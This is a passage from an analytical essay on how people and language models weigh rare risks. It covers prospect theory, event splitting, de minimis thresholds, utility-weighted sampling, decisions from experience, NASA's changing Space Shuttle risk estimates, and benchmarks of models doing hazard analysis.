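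The objection is weaker when there are no other risks to pool. If an engineer is responsible for one plant and a single failure would end its operation, she can't rely on a thousand other plants to offset the loss. Rare losses also matter most in cases like hers, so the objection doesn't settle whether she should give them extra weight.

Buchak's defence supports pessimism better than insensitivity. An agent that squares probabilities gives a 90% loss a weight of 0.99 and a 1% prize a weight of only 0.0001, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's students gave too little weight to likely losses and too much to unlikely prizes. Her theory allows risk functions of other shapes, including the students', but it is harder to see why a careful person would want to treat a 30% risk and a 40% risk almost alike. Greater ability could therefore reduce insensitivity without reducing any pessimism. If so, two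 highly intelligent agents could agree on every probability and still pay very different amounts for safety.

### Splitting one loss into ten

So far the number of scenarios has stayed fixed. But how someone divides a risk into scenarios can change its total weight, even if they get every probability right, because the weighting curve is steepest near zero.

Suppose a plant has a 1% chance of an accident that costs 1,000. An analyst then lists ten mutually exclusive ways it could happen, each with a probability of 0.1%, so the total estimated risk is still 1%. On Tversky and Kahneman's curve, the accident has a weight of 0.040 as a single entry. Each of the ten entries has a weight of 0.0084, for a total of 0.084 if they are weighed separately. An agent that weighs them this way and values money in proportion to its amount would pay about 40 to avoid the accident before reading the list and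 84 afterwards.

In the car experiment, splitting a cause into two branches led people to believe it accounted for a larger share of failures. Here, the agent's beliefs stay the same and only its decision weights change. An observer who saw it pay 84 might wrongly conclude that it had discovered new risks or become more averse to the old ones.

In the original version of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky weighted each outcome's probability separately. They acknowledged in 1992 that this can lead to choices few people would defend. If the ten equal losses are replaced with losses of 981, 982, 983 and so on to 990, every possible loss is smaller than 1,000, and the chance of losing anything is still 1%. Yet with separate weights, the ten losses count as about 83 and the single loss of 1,000 as 40, so the agent would choose the worse gamble. One remedy is to assume that people notice and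 discard an option that is plainly worse, and to rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

Cumulative prospect theory, the version Tversky and Kahneman introduced in 1992, avoids the problem in a neater way. It ranks the losses from worst to least bad and applies the curve to running totals of probability. The worst loss gets the weight of a 0.1% chance, which is 0.0084. The second gets the difference between the weights of a 0.2% chance and a 0.1% chance, or 0.0135 − 0.0084 = 0.0051. This continues down to the tenth, which adds about 0.0027. All the intermediate terms cancel, so the total is the weight of a 1% chance:

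[w(0.001) − 0] + [w(0.002) − w(0.001)] + … + [w(0.010) − w(0.009)] = w(0.010) = 0.040

If all ten losses are 1,000, the agent pays 40, the same as for a single entry. When the losses differ, the total weight is still 0.040, but the worst ones get the largest shares. If the losses run from 550 to 1,450 in equal steps, the average is still 1,000, but the price rises from about 40 to about 44. The rise reflects information about how bad the accident could be, not the length of the list. Buchak's theory also uses running totals, so her agent pays 19.9 for ten equal losses or for one.

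People may not simply add up the probabilities of the events that lead to the same outcome. In experiments during the 1990s, the economists Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden, and later Steven Humphrey, reported *event-splitting effects*, in which an outcome influenced people's choices more when the experimenters split the event that produced it into smaller events with the same total probability. These experiments were part of a dispute about regret theory, which holds that people compare what they get with what they would have got from the other option. Some choices that had seemed to support regret theory may instead have resulted from how researchers divided the events in their displays.

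Cumulative prospect theory rules out splitting effects of this kind, so its mathematical advantage may make it worse at describing people. Tversky and Kahneman similarly conceded that the new theory could no longer explain their earlier finding that people sometimes choose an unambiguously worse gamble when its inferiority is hard to see.

The experiments show that splitting matters, but not why. People might give each small event its own weight, as the original theory implied, or they might just count how many entries in a display favour each option and ignore much of the difference in probability. An engineer who weighs each entry separately would pay 84 in the example above, but one who counts entries could pay almost anything. So the experiments are a reason to expect a longer list to get some extra weight, but they don't show that ten entries would double it.

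### Ignoring all ten

Splitting a risk into several entries can also lead an agent to ignore it. Under a *de minimis* rule, an agent ignores any risk whose probability is below some threshold, usually to save effort or to keep far-fetched dangers from dominating its decisions. If the threshold is 0.5%, the agent will take the 1% accident seriously when it appears as one entry, but ignore it completely when it is split into ten entries that each fall below the threshold.

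| How the agent weighs a 1% chance of losing 1,000 | Price to avoid it as one scenario | Price to avoid it as ten scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| By probability | 10 | 10 |
| By the 1992 curve, each scenario separately | 40 | 84 |
| By the 1992 curve, with running totals | 40 | 40 |
| By squaring, as in Buchak's example | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| By probability, ignoring scenarios below 0.5% | 10 | 0 |

The last agent becomes bolder as its analysis becomes more detailed. In *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020), the philosophers Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson argue that thresholds like this should not be part of a theory of how people ought to decide. One of their objections is that using a threshold can lead someone to ignore a harm that is certain to happen. If a person is sure to die in one of 1,000 equally likely ways, each way has a probability of 0.1%, and someone who applied the threshold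 to each way separately would ignore them all.

The natural fix is to compare the threshold with the total probability of a harm, not with the probability of each scenario that leads to it. Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that ordinary people, with limited time and information, could not use a principle that avoided the first problem. An agent must find the scenarios and add up their probabilities before it knows whether it may ignore them, so the revised rule no longer saves the effort that made the original attractive. An engineer who has found only three of the ten ways the accident could happen would calculate a total of 0.3% and dismiss the risk. If she went on to find a sixth, her total would be 0.6%, and she would have to take the accident seriously.

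## Simulating disasters more often than they happen

An agent that decides by imagining possible outcomes one at a time may never think of the rare ones, whereas an agent with a threshold has at least identified the risks it ignores. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, 2018) gives the example of riding a motorcycle without a helmet. Suppose the ride has a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster worth −1,000,000,000 units of utility, and every other outcome is worth at most 1 unit either way. The ride is worth about −1,000 units on average, so it is a very bad idea. But a rider who imagines outcomes in proportion to their probability would have to imagine almost 700,000 of them to have an even chance of including the disaster.

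Each imagined outcome is a *sample*, or draw. With any realistic number of draws, the rider will almost certainly set off without her helmet because the disaster never comes to mind, even if she has every probability right and gives every outcome its proper decision weight. Even in Russian roulette, where the chance of death is one in six, someone who imagined outcomes this way would need 51 draws to be 99.99% sure of thinking of the bullet.

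### Half the draws for a 0.1% failure

*Importance sampling*, a popular method in statistics and computer science, lets an agent imagine a disaster far more often than it happens without overrating it. Take a system that has a 0.001 chance of a failure costing 1,000 and costs nothing when it runs normally, so the expected loss is 1. The method has three steps:

1. The agent chooses how often to imagine each outcome. If p is an outcome's real probability, q is the share of draws the agent gives it. Here the agent gives the failure half the draws, so p is 0.001 and q is 0.5.
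2. The agent draws outcomes according to q and gives each one a correction factor of p/q. The factor is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 for a failure and 0.999/0.5 = 1.998 for a normal run.
3. The agent multiplies the cost of each draw by its factor, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the factors. This division is called *normalising*.

Suppose ten draws produce five failures and five normal runs. The corrected costs add up to 5 × 0.002 × 1,000 = 10, and the factors add up to 5 × 0.002 + 5 × 1.998 = 10, which gives the correct estimated loss of 10/10 = 1. The agent would therefore pay only 1 to remove the risk of failure, even though it imagined failure 500 times as often as its probability warrants. Someone who could see only what the agent was imagining might conclude that it was obsessed with failure.

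With only two outcomes, the agent could have multiplied 1,000 by 0.001 instead. The method is useful when there are too many possible outcomes to consider them all, so the agent has to judge from a few.

The choice of q matters a great deal when draws are scarce. Lieder and colleagues use a standard result for the q that makes the estimate vary least from one set of draws to the next. It gives each outcome a share of draws proportional to its probability times the distance of its value from the average:

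q(outcome) ∝ p(outcome) × |value − average value|

In the example, the average value is −1. The failure scores 0.001 × 999 = 0.999, and a normal run scores 0.999 × 1 = 0.999. The scores are equal, so giving the failure half the draws was the best choice.

The agent can't apply this rule directly, because the rule requires the average value, which the agent is trying to work out. Lieder and colleagues suggest that people use the average from similar past decisions instead, or zero if they have no such experience. They call the resulting method *utility-weighted sampling*.

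They also suggest how memory could produce most of this oversampling. If each experience leaves a memory whose strength is proportional to how far the outcome was from what the person expected, extreme outcomes will come to mind more often, in roughly the right proportions. A gambler who has lost $1 1,345 times and won $1,000 once might be about as likely to recall the win as a loss. Under the rule, p/q is proportional to 1 divided by the outcome's distance from the average, so the gambler can correct for this without knowing any probabilities, by discounting each memory by how extreme it is.

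### When there are too few draws

From memory, the agent can judge only how often outcomes come to mind relative to each other, so the method needs the normalising step. But normalising biases the estimate when there are few draws. After a single draw, the agent divides the factor by itself and gets 1, so it treats the outcome it imagined as certain. In the example, it estimates the loss at 1,000 half the time and at 0 the other half, for an average of 500.

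| Number of draws | Chance that every draw is the failure | Average estimate of the loss (correct: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 500 |
| 2 | 25% | 250.5 |
| 5 | 3% | 32.6 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2.3 |
| 20 | about 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.1 |

Most of the excess comes from the rare occasions when the agent imagines only failures. The agent in this model overrates bad outcomes because it has imagined too few outcomes, not because it decides to give the bad ones extra decision weight. The error shrinks as it imagines more outcomes.

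Lieder and colleagues argue that a hurried agent should accept this bias. An agent that drew ten outcomes in proportion to their probability would be right on average, but it would estimate the loss at 0 about 99% of the time and at 100 or more otherwise. In Russian roulette, a single utility-weighted draw is almost always the bullet, so the player overestimates the danger sixfold but makes the right choice.

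The agent can also take worthwhile risks. Suppose the system earns 3 on each normal run and still has a 0.001 chance of losing 1,000, so running it gains about 2 on average. If the agent guesses an average of zero, it will give the failure about a quarter of its draws. Under the rule, it can then decide by counting whether it drew more good or bad outcomes. It will run the system 75% of the time with one draw and 95% of the time with nine. If a normal run earned only a third, running the system would be a mistake, which the agent would make 25% of the time with one draw and 5% with nine. Thinking for longer therefore makes the agent more likely to run the system in the first case and less likely in the second.

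More draws don't always help. In the original example, where a normal run has a loss of exactly 0, an agent that guessed an average of 0 would imagine only the failure. It would keep estimating the loss at 1,000, however long it thought. Lieder and colleagues predict that, for certain decisions, people's attitudes to risk will become more biased the more they think.

### Murders, traffic tickets and doors

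If people recall events in this way and judge from a few memories, they should overestimate how often extreme events happen. Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people online how many American adults had experienced each of 37 events in 2015, and excluded 22 who failed attention checks. Participants earned a bonus for accuracy and rated how extreme each event was. The more extreme the event, the more they tended to overestimate its frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.46. Their average estimate was about 160 times too high for murder and about 10 times too high for suicide. They slightly underestimated traffic tickets, and their estimate of how many people had moved home was about half the true figure.

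This is weak evidence for the model, because the extreme events were also mostly the rare ones (a rank correlation of −0.67). Random errors raise estimates of anything rare, as they would for someone who misremembered Bob's breakfasts. Lieder and colleagues therefore used experiments by Christopher Madan, Elliot Ludvig and Marcia Spetch in which extreme and moderate outcomes were equally common. Participants made hundreds of choices between doors on a screen. Choosing one door lost them either 40 points or nothing, with equal chances, and choosing another always lost them 20. When asked afterwards about the risky door, most people thought of the 40-point loss first, and on average they judged it more frequent than losing nothing.

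In their slides on this work, *Overweighting extreme events reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths report that people who thought the large loss was more frequent chose the risky door less often (a correlation of −0.48). For a similar door with gains, the correlation between the judged frequency of the large gain and risk taking was only 0.16. The loss result suggests that at least some of what looks like extra decision weight is a mistaken belief about frequency, although a correlation can't show that the belief caused the caution.

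The model also predicted choices between lotteries with stated odds fairly well. The researchers fitted it to one set of problems from a prediction tournament and tested it on 60 others. Its average squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.084 for cumulative prospect theory. But a version of prospect theory that allows for randomness in people's choices had an error of only 0.012, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer sampling to decision weights. The model also failed to reproduce some known choices in which people seem to distort stated probabilities regardless of what the outcome is worth.

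A more serious weakness is that nobody measured how many outcomes participants imagined. The researchers chose the number that best fitted the participants' choices, which was ten for the stated lotteries, four for Madan's doors and two for a similar set of experiments. Lieder and colleagues admit that imagining an outcome may take so little effort that a rational person would do it many more times, which should make the biases much smaller than they are. They suggest paying or instructing people to simulate a decision more often, which should reduce the influence of extreme events. This experiment would test the claim directly, but they did not run it.

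A rival account with almost the same title, *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making*, proposes a different q, in which the right amount of extra attention to extremes depends on how much time the agent has. This addresses a gap in Lieder and colleagues' argument. Their rule minimises the estimate's variance and ignores its bias, on the grounds that the bias shrinks faster as draws accumulate. But the model is meant to explain hurried decisions, which rely on only one or two draws, and the bias is still large at that point. Both accounts treat extra attention to disasters as a sensible use of limited time, and both are meant to explain why people overweight rare outcomes in lotteries, so explaining that pattern can't show which rule people follow, if they follow either.

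### Learning the odds by trying

Memory can favour a disaster only if the person has seen or heard of it. Psychologists distinguish *decisions from description*, in which people read the odds, from *decisions from experience*, in which they learn by trying the options. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues compared the two in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), with 100 students in Israel who played for real money. Half read the odds. The others could press each of two buttons as often as they liked to see sample payoffs, before making one choice that counted.

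In one problem, students could lose 3 points for sure or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The sure loss was slightly better on average. Of the students who read the odds, 64% chose the sure loss, compared with 28% of those who sampled outcomes instead. If an observer knew the true odds and saw only the choices, the samplers would seem to give the rare loss too little decision weight.

But many of the students had hardly seen the rare event. Across the study's six problems, they pressed the buttons a median of 15 times, or about seven times per button, and in 78% of cases the rare event came up less often than its probability implied. In the problem above, 12 of the 25 samplers had seen the 32-point loss less often than expected, and all 12 took the gamble. Of the 13 who had seen it at least as often as expected, only 6 did.

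The chance that n draws all miss an event with probability p is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 5% event and ten draws, this is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60.

| Probability of the event | Missed in 10 draws | Missed in 20 draws | Missed in 50 draws | Missed in 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

More sampling can therefore give a rare event more influence even if people weigh what they see in the same way. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of losing 1,000, an expected loss of 50, and people can buy protection for 30. Each person takes the share of failures they have seen as the probability and weights the loss by it. After ten draws, 40% will have seen a failure, and only they will buy. After 50 draws, a person needs to have seen at least two failures to think the protection worthwhile, and 72% will have done so. An observer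 might think that the people who took 50 draws were more averse to risk than those who took ten, although they had only sampled more.

If the protection cost 70, which is more than it is worth, longer sampling would have the opposite effect and fewer people would buy it. After ten draws, 40% would buy it, because anyone who has seen a failure thinks the risk is at least 10%. After 50 draws, only 24% would. Small samples lead most people to take too much risk when a loss is rare, and make a minority far too cautious.

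Hertwig and colleagues think the same thing explains why doctors and parents disagree about vaccination. About 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Parents and doctors can both read this figure online, but a doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has a 93% chance of never having seen such a seizure, and may worry about it less.

### What small samples leave unexplained

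Larger samples may not be enough if people forget most of what they have seen. In the study by Hertwig and colleagues, the second half of each student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, and the first half only 59%. Since a rare event seldom appears in the latest draws, someone who relies on them will underrate it even after a long search. But *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) found that later draws had extra influence only when people could choose when to stop. The students may simply have stopped once they had decided based on the latest draws.

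Wulff and colleagues combined 80 data sets, with about 45,000 decisions by 4,400 people who learned about their options by sampling outcomes. The median number of draws before a choice was 20, and in 36% of cases people never saw at least one possible outcome. When one option was safe and the other risky, people who sampled made choices consistent with overweighting rare events about 20 percentage points less often than people who read the odds. The difference was larger for rarer events. When both options were risky, it almost disappeared on one measure and was much smaller on the other.

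Small samples were the largest cause of the difference, but some of it remained when people's samples matched the true odds almost exactly. Barron and Ursino (2013) had already argued in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that sampling error explains only part of why people underweight rare events. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar had earlier suggested that it was the cause. Wulff and colleagues also found signs that people weigh probabilities differently after sampling than after reading the odds, at least when one option is safe.

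Lieder and colleagues suggest that part of the remainder arises because people who read the odds imagine both options together and dwell on the cases where the results differ most, whereas people who learn by trying recall each option's extremes separately. They compared their model for stated odds with a version in which people can recall only outcomes they have experienced, and this correctly predicted the direction of the difference in 95% of the tournament's test problems. On this account, people who have lived through a disaster recall it too often, while those who have not cannot recall it at all. Further experience should therefore usually make the first group bolder and the second more careful.

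## The Space Shuttle: how risk estimates changed as more failures were modelled

In most of the experiments on imagined outcomes, nobody recorded which outcomes people had thought of, but engineers who assess risk write their scenarios down. NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two vehicles with their crews, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Over those decades, analysts published several estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle, based on increasingly detailed lists of what could go wrong.

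### Adding up accident sequences

Most of these estimates came from *probabilistic risk assessment*. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* (Boyer, 2017) explains the method with a leak of hydrazine, a toxic and flammable fuel. The leak is an *initiating event*, the first thing to go wrong. An *event tree* branches at each point that affects the outcome, such as whether sensors detect the leak and whether valves shut it off. Analysts use fault trees to work out the probability of each branch.

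Suppose a leak occurs on 1 flight in 1,000. Sensors detect 90% of leaks, and valves shut off 80% of those. A leak has a 1% chance of destroying the spacecraft if the valves shut it off, 20% if they fail to, and 30% if the sensors don't detect it.

| Accident sequence | Calculation | Probability of losing the spacecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Leak detected and shut off | 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.01 | 0.0000072 |
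| Leak detected but not shut off | 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.0000360 |
| Leak not detected | 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.3 | 0.0000300 |
| Total | | 0.0000732 |

Hydrazine leaks therefore destroy about 1 flight in 14,000. The analysts repeat this for every initiating event and combine the results.

Omitting one cause of failure can make a risk estimate far too low. Boyer considers a system that fails only if two valves both fail, each with a probability of 0.001. If the valves fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.000001. But a design or maintenance error could disable both. If 4.7% of valve failures have such a shared cause, the probability rises to about 0.000048, which is 48 times as high. Ignoring a shared cause makes the estimate too low when analysts multiply the probabilities of backups failing, but too high when they add up the probabilities of separate ways to fail, as with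 the power cut that also stopped the pump.

### The published totals

NASA had distrusted such calculations since the Apollo programme. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, a General Electric study put the chance of landing a man on the moon and bringing him home at less than 5%. Six of the seven attempts to land then succeeded, and all seven crews came home. *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) attributes the Apollo overestimates of risk to deliberately pessimistic figures for each subsystem. If a mission depends on 100 subsystems that each fail once in 1,000 flights, it succeeds about 90% of the time. An analyst who cautiously assumes a failure rate of 3 in 100 for each subsystem will calculate a chance of success below 5%.

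Early Shuttle studies made the opposite mistake. NASA required analysts to treat its experts' opinions as data, and the experts put the chance of a solid rocket booster failing at 1 in 100,000 per flight. A booster joint failed on the 25th flight and destroyed Challenger. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

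After Challenger, NASA reviewed its list of critical items, the parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle or end the mission, and the list grew from 2,369 items to 4,686. NASA rated these parts by how serious their failure would be, but the list gave no overall probability of failure. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that two later pilot studies traced most of the risk to a small number of the items. The studies also found several important failure scenarios that NASA's earlier analyses had missed, so even a list of thousands of parts can leave out important ways to fail.

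The table shows the main published estimates. Several come from a chart in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014).

| Date | Chance of loss per flight | What the estimate covered | Main contributors and revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1980s | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A small study, heavily dependent on expert opinion | Boosters put at 1 in 100,000 |
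| 1986 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 | Opinions of engineers and managers | – |
| 1989 | 1 in 78 (median) | Ascent only, mainly accidents that could endanger a nuclear payload | – |
| 1995 | 1 in 131 | All phases of flight, but micrometeoroid damage only to the heat-shield tiles | Main engines and Orbiter largest, at about 1 in 340 each |
| 1998 | 1 in 234 | A limited set of failures | – |
| 2006 | 1 in 67 | Included debris strikes on ascent and in orbit, and crew error on entry | Ascent debris largest, at 1 in 250 |
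| 2009 | 1 in 85 | Added aborted ascents and docking | Ascent debris and crew error down, shared failure of power units up |
| 2011 | 1 in 90 | The last version of the model | – |

Not everyone was optimistic before Challenger. The same chart includes an early estimate of 1 in 35 by an analyst named Weatherwax. (The chart dates the 1 in 131 estimate to 1985, apparently by mistake, and The New York Times reported the 1995 figure as 1 in 145.)

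The total estimated risk more than tripled between 1998 and 2006, when analysts modelled the Shuttle much more fully. But including more failures did not always produce a higher total. The 1989 study gave a higher risk for the ascent alone than the 1995 study gave for the whole flight. Unless the two studies defined failure differently, the 1995 analysts must have given accidents on ascent much lower probabilities.

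### Why the estimate fell after 2006

An estimate of total risk can change because analysts add scenarios, revise the probabilities of existing ones, or assess a vehicle that engineers have altered. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, gives enough detail to distinguish these causes for the 2006 and 2009 assessments.

| Cause of loss | 2006 | 2009 | Reason for the change |
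|---|---|---|---|
| Micrometeoroids and orbital debris | 1 in 320 | 1 in 277 | Revised damage estimates, mostly offset by repair and rescue plans |
| Debris on ascent | 1 in 250 | 1 in 840 | Less foam coming loose, and repair and rescue plans |
| Main engine failure | 1 in 670 | 1 in 652 | Little change |
| Crew error on entry | 1 in 910 | 1 in 1,220 | New data |
| Shaft seal in a booster's power unit | 1 in 3,150 | 1 in 5,890 | Redesigned seal |
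| Shared failure of the Orbiter's power units on entry | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 7,350 | New data |

The new scenarios made little difference to the estimated risk. Including aborted ascents made the model much more complicated but added less than 1% to the risk. Most of the fall in the estimate came from changes to the vehicle and how NASA operated it. After foam from the fuel tank fatally damaged Columbia's wing, engineers reduced the amount of foam that came loose, and astronauts began inspecting the heat shield in orbit. NASA also planned for repairs and for rescuing a stranded crew. The estimated probability of losing a Shuttle to ascent debris fell by 0.0028, while the total probability of losing a Shuttle fell by about 0.0032.

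The estimated risk from micrometeoroids and orbital debris is almost unchanged, but Hamlin and colleagues call this a coincidence. After Columbia, NASA re-examined how much damage the wing's carbon panels could take, which on its own would have roughly doubled the estimate. New inspections, repairs and rescue plans brought it back down.

The estimated risk of crew error on entry fell while the list of modelled failures grew. Analysts first calculated it with a general method for predicting human error, then used Bayes's rule to update it with data from landings and simulators. If they had given the original estimate as much weight as 1.1 fatal errors in 1,000 landings, another 340 landings without a fatal error would have lowered it to 1.1 in 1,340, or about 1 in 1,220, which matches the published change.

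This matches only half of the example of agent B, which lowered its estimates for known failures while its total rose. Here the total fell too, and the new data on landings was unrelated to the added scenarios.

Between the 1995 and 2006 models, the total estimated risk per flight rose from 0.0076 to 0.0149, although the estimate for the main engines fell. The 1995 model gave the engines a 0.0029 chance per flight of failing to contain hot gas and debris, and the 2006 model gave catastrophic engine failure a 0.0015 chance. Debris on ascent and in orbit accounted for 0.0071 of the 2006 total, and the 1995 study had left out part of that risk. The lower engine figure may reflect a safer engine more than a better estimate, because NASA redesigned the engines between the two studies. The two models may also have defined engine failure differently.

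### The risk the first crews ran

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used a late version of the model to estimate how dangerous earlier flights had been. Boyer describes this as starting at the end of the programme and undoing the design changes. The estimated chance of losing the crew was 1 in 12 on the first flight, and the estimated risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights.

Benjamin and colleagues report that the risk fell by about 40% after the redesign that followed Challenger, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 17 on Boyer's version of the chart. In the late 1990s NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank. More foam then broke off and hit the Orbiter, which raised the risk by about 80%. Repairs and new procedures after Columbia cut it by about 35%.

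If these figures are roughly right, the official risk estimates rose even as engineers removed much of the Shuttle's original danger. The 2006 estimate of 1 in 67 was far higher than those of the early 1980s because NASA had learned about ways the Shuttle could fail that had been there all along.

Benjamin and colleagues also estimated what a detailed assessment would have shown at the time, without the lessons of the two accidents. Before the 25th flight, the real risk was about five times what analysts could have calculated. By 1997, the real risk was roughly 1 in 38, about three times what a detailed assessment would have shown, which puts that assessment at about 1 in 114. Analysts had reached a similar figure, 1 in 131, in 1995. Those analysts may have estimated the risk from the failures they understood fairly accurately and still missed most of the total risk.

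The early figures may be too high, because the people who built the model knew which failures had happened. The first 24 flights all succeeded, which had only about a 12% chance of happening if the risk was 1 in 12 per flight, and 8% if it was 1 in 10, so either NASA was lucky or the model overstates the early risk.

It is also hard to say whether the accidents came from missing scenarios or from probabilities that were too low. Paté-Cornell and Dillon describe a study from the early 1990s in which analysts linked debris from the tank's foam insulation to damage to the tiles. In 2003 the foam broke a carbon panel on the wing instead. Analysts knew about the scenario and underestimated it if it is defined as "foam damages the heat shield", but they may not have listed it if it is defined as "foam breaks a wing panel". Benjamin and colleagues avoid the problem by grouping "unknown or underappreciated"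 risks together.

### Two losses in 135 flights

Two losses in 135 flights is a rate of about 1 in 68. If the risk was the same on every flight, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 19 to 1 in 560. That range includes every total in the table from 1989 onwards. Even at a risk of 1 in 234 per flight, the chance of losing two or more vehicles in 135 flights would be about 11%. At the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, it would be about one in a million. The record is enough to reject the managers' figure, but not to determine which of the later assessments was best.

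Hamlin and colleagues compare their estimate of 1 in 85 with the two losses in the first 129 flights, a rate of 1 in 65, and conclude that they agree well. But their estimate describes the Shuttle in 2009, and both losses happened before the repairs that made it safer. The 22 flights after Columbia, which all landed safely, are a fairer test. A run of 22 safe flights would happen 77% of the time if the risk were 1 in 85 and 56% of the time if it were 1 in 38, so these flights are also weak evidence for the estimate.

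### Failures outside the model

*Completeness uncertainty* is doubt about whether a model includes all the scenarios that matter, as distinct from doubt about the numbers in it. In 2009 NASA's analysts put a 90% range of 1 in 59 to 1 in 123 around their estimate. A post-Challenger review published by the National Academies had proposed something similar, a curve whose width shows how much analysts know. But a range that comes from varying a model's inputs can't account for an accident that the model leaves out. The 1995 study had a range of 1 in 76 to 1 in 230, and the later estimate for 1997 was 1 in 38, well outside that range.

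Analysts know about some of the risks their models omit. The 2009 model, for example, excluded spacewalks, payload hazards and most work on the ground, which NASA could have assessed separately. Unknown failures are harder to allow for, as the car experiment showed.

Nuclear power is a similar case. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated that a reactor core would melt once in 20,000 years of operation. Benjamin and colleagues count three core-melt accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one in 5,000, which is four times the study's estimate. They attribute only Fukushima to a known risk. At Three Mile Island, operators lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, which the study had not considered, and the errors at Chernobyl were of a kind that existing analyses did not cover. Known risks therefore caused about one accident in 15,000 reactor-years, close to the study's estimate.

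We would expect this from an accurate list that is too short, but three accidents are weak evidence. A single accident in 15,000 years is compatible with a true rate between about one in 2,700 years and one in 590,000. The study was also about American reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different design.

Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding a margin to the known risk, based on the record of earlier programmes. For a new system built under time pressure with unfamiliar technology, where cost is given at least as much priority as safety, they suggest a margin of about four times the known risk. If the listed failures add up to 1 in 100, the total becomes 5 in 100. They suggest no margin for a system if it or an equivalent system has flown at least 125 times and the risk has levelled off. Engineers can use these margins to allow for unlisted failures before a system has its own record, though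 the margins are based on only a few programmes.

But a total can also be too high. Paté-Cornell and Dillon found that the software NASA was developing around 2000 treated accident sequences as separate even when they shared events, which can count the same accident twice. The models also assumed that any failure of a critical part would destroy the vehicle, although a crew can sometimes recover. But they left out less critical parts and nearly all mistakes by astronauts, which would lower the total. Paté-Cornell and Dillon could not tell whether these errors together made the total too high or too low.

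Cautious guesses can also make a scenario look more important than it is. A crack in a turbine wheel entered the list of the ten largest risks in 2009, at 1 in 6,640. Analysts had rejected the old probability because they could not substantiate it, and their replacement did not account for the inspections that NASA already used to find such cracks. Hamlin and colleagues expected the scenario to drop off the list once the model included those inspections.

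An analyst who raises a failure's probability to be on the safe side gives that failure extra weight in the decision, but records the extra weight as a belief about how likely the failure is. Managers who read the figure as a best estimate may then add their own safety margin and so count the same caution twice. For this reason, Paté-Cornell and Dillon warn against mixing deliberately pessimistic figures with average failure rates.

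## Language models as they grow and reason longer

The Shuttle's analysts lengthened their list of failures over decades, while engineers were changing the vehicle. A language model can, within seconds, list ways a system could fail. Researchers can ask the same model again with no memory of its earlier answers, give it more time to reason, or switch to a larger one. In principle, this makes it much easier to study the number of scenarios separately from the weight given to each.

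So far, researchers have mostly studied how models weight outcomes, and there is far less evidence on whether more capable models consider more failure scenarios. Most newer models choose between gambles roughly as if they weighted each outcome by its probability. This is evidence against the idea that more capable models give rare failures more weight, but few of these tests used rare outcomes.

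### Long lists and wide searches

The length of a list is a poor measure of how many distinct, real failures a model has considered. Suppose engineers know of 15 ways a pump can fail. A model lists 10, of which 9 are real and distinct, so it covers 60% of the known failures. With more time to reason, it lists 25. Ten of these repeat other entries in different words, 5 can't happen, and 10 are real and distinct. The list is two and a half times as long, but coverage rises only to 67%.

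*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) comes close to measuring coverage. It uses STPA, a method for finding commands that would be dangerous for a controller to give or fail to give. Several models analyse a system, and keyword patterns check which of a set of safety principles each analysis mentions. The study scores each model separately and then all of them together. To check that long answers don't score well just because of their length, the researchers searched 13 analyses of a car's automatic braking system for seven principles meant for AI analysis tools, which shouldn't appear there. Six never matched, and the seventh matched once by mistake. This check is useful, but keywords can't show whether a failure is real or whether a model has described the same one twice.

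False entries are also hard to count, because the expert list may be incomplete. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a model had to decide which hazards could lead to which losses in five examples from a handbook. For a radiation therapy system, it found every link in the handbook, but judging by its score, about half the links it proposed were not in the handbook. Some of these extra links were correct, such as the one between non-patients' exposure to radiation and injuries to non-patients. The researchers supplied the hazards, so the test doesn't show how many hazards a model would find on its own.

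Models can also miss dangers that arise only from a combination of events. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) tested five older models, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 60 scenarios. When a single sensor exceeded its limit, the models answered correctly at least 97.5% of the time. When several readings were high but all were below their limits, no model consistently gave a precautionary warning. A search that considers one component at a time would miss the same dangers, however long it ran.

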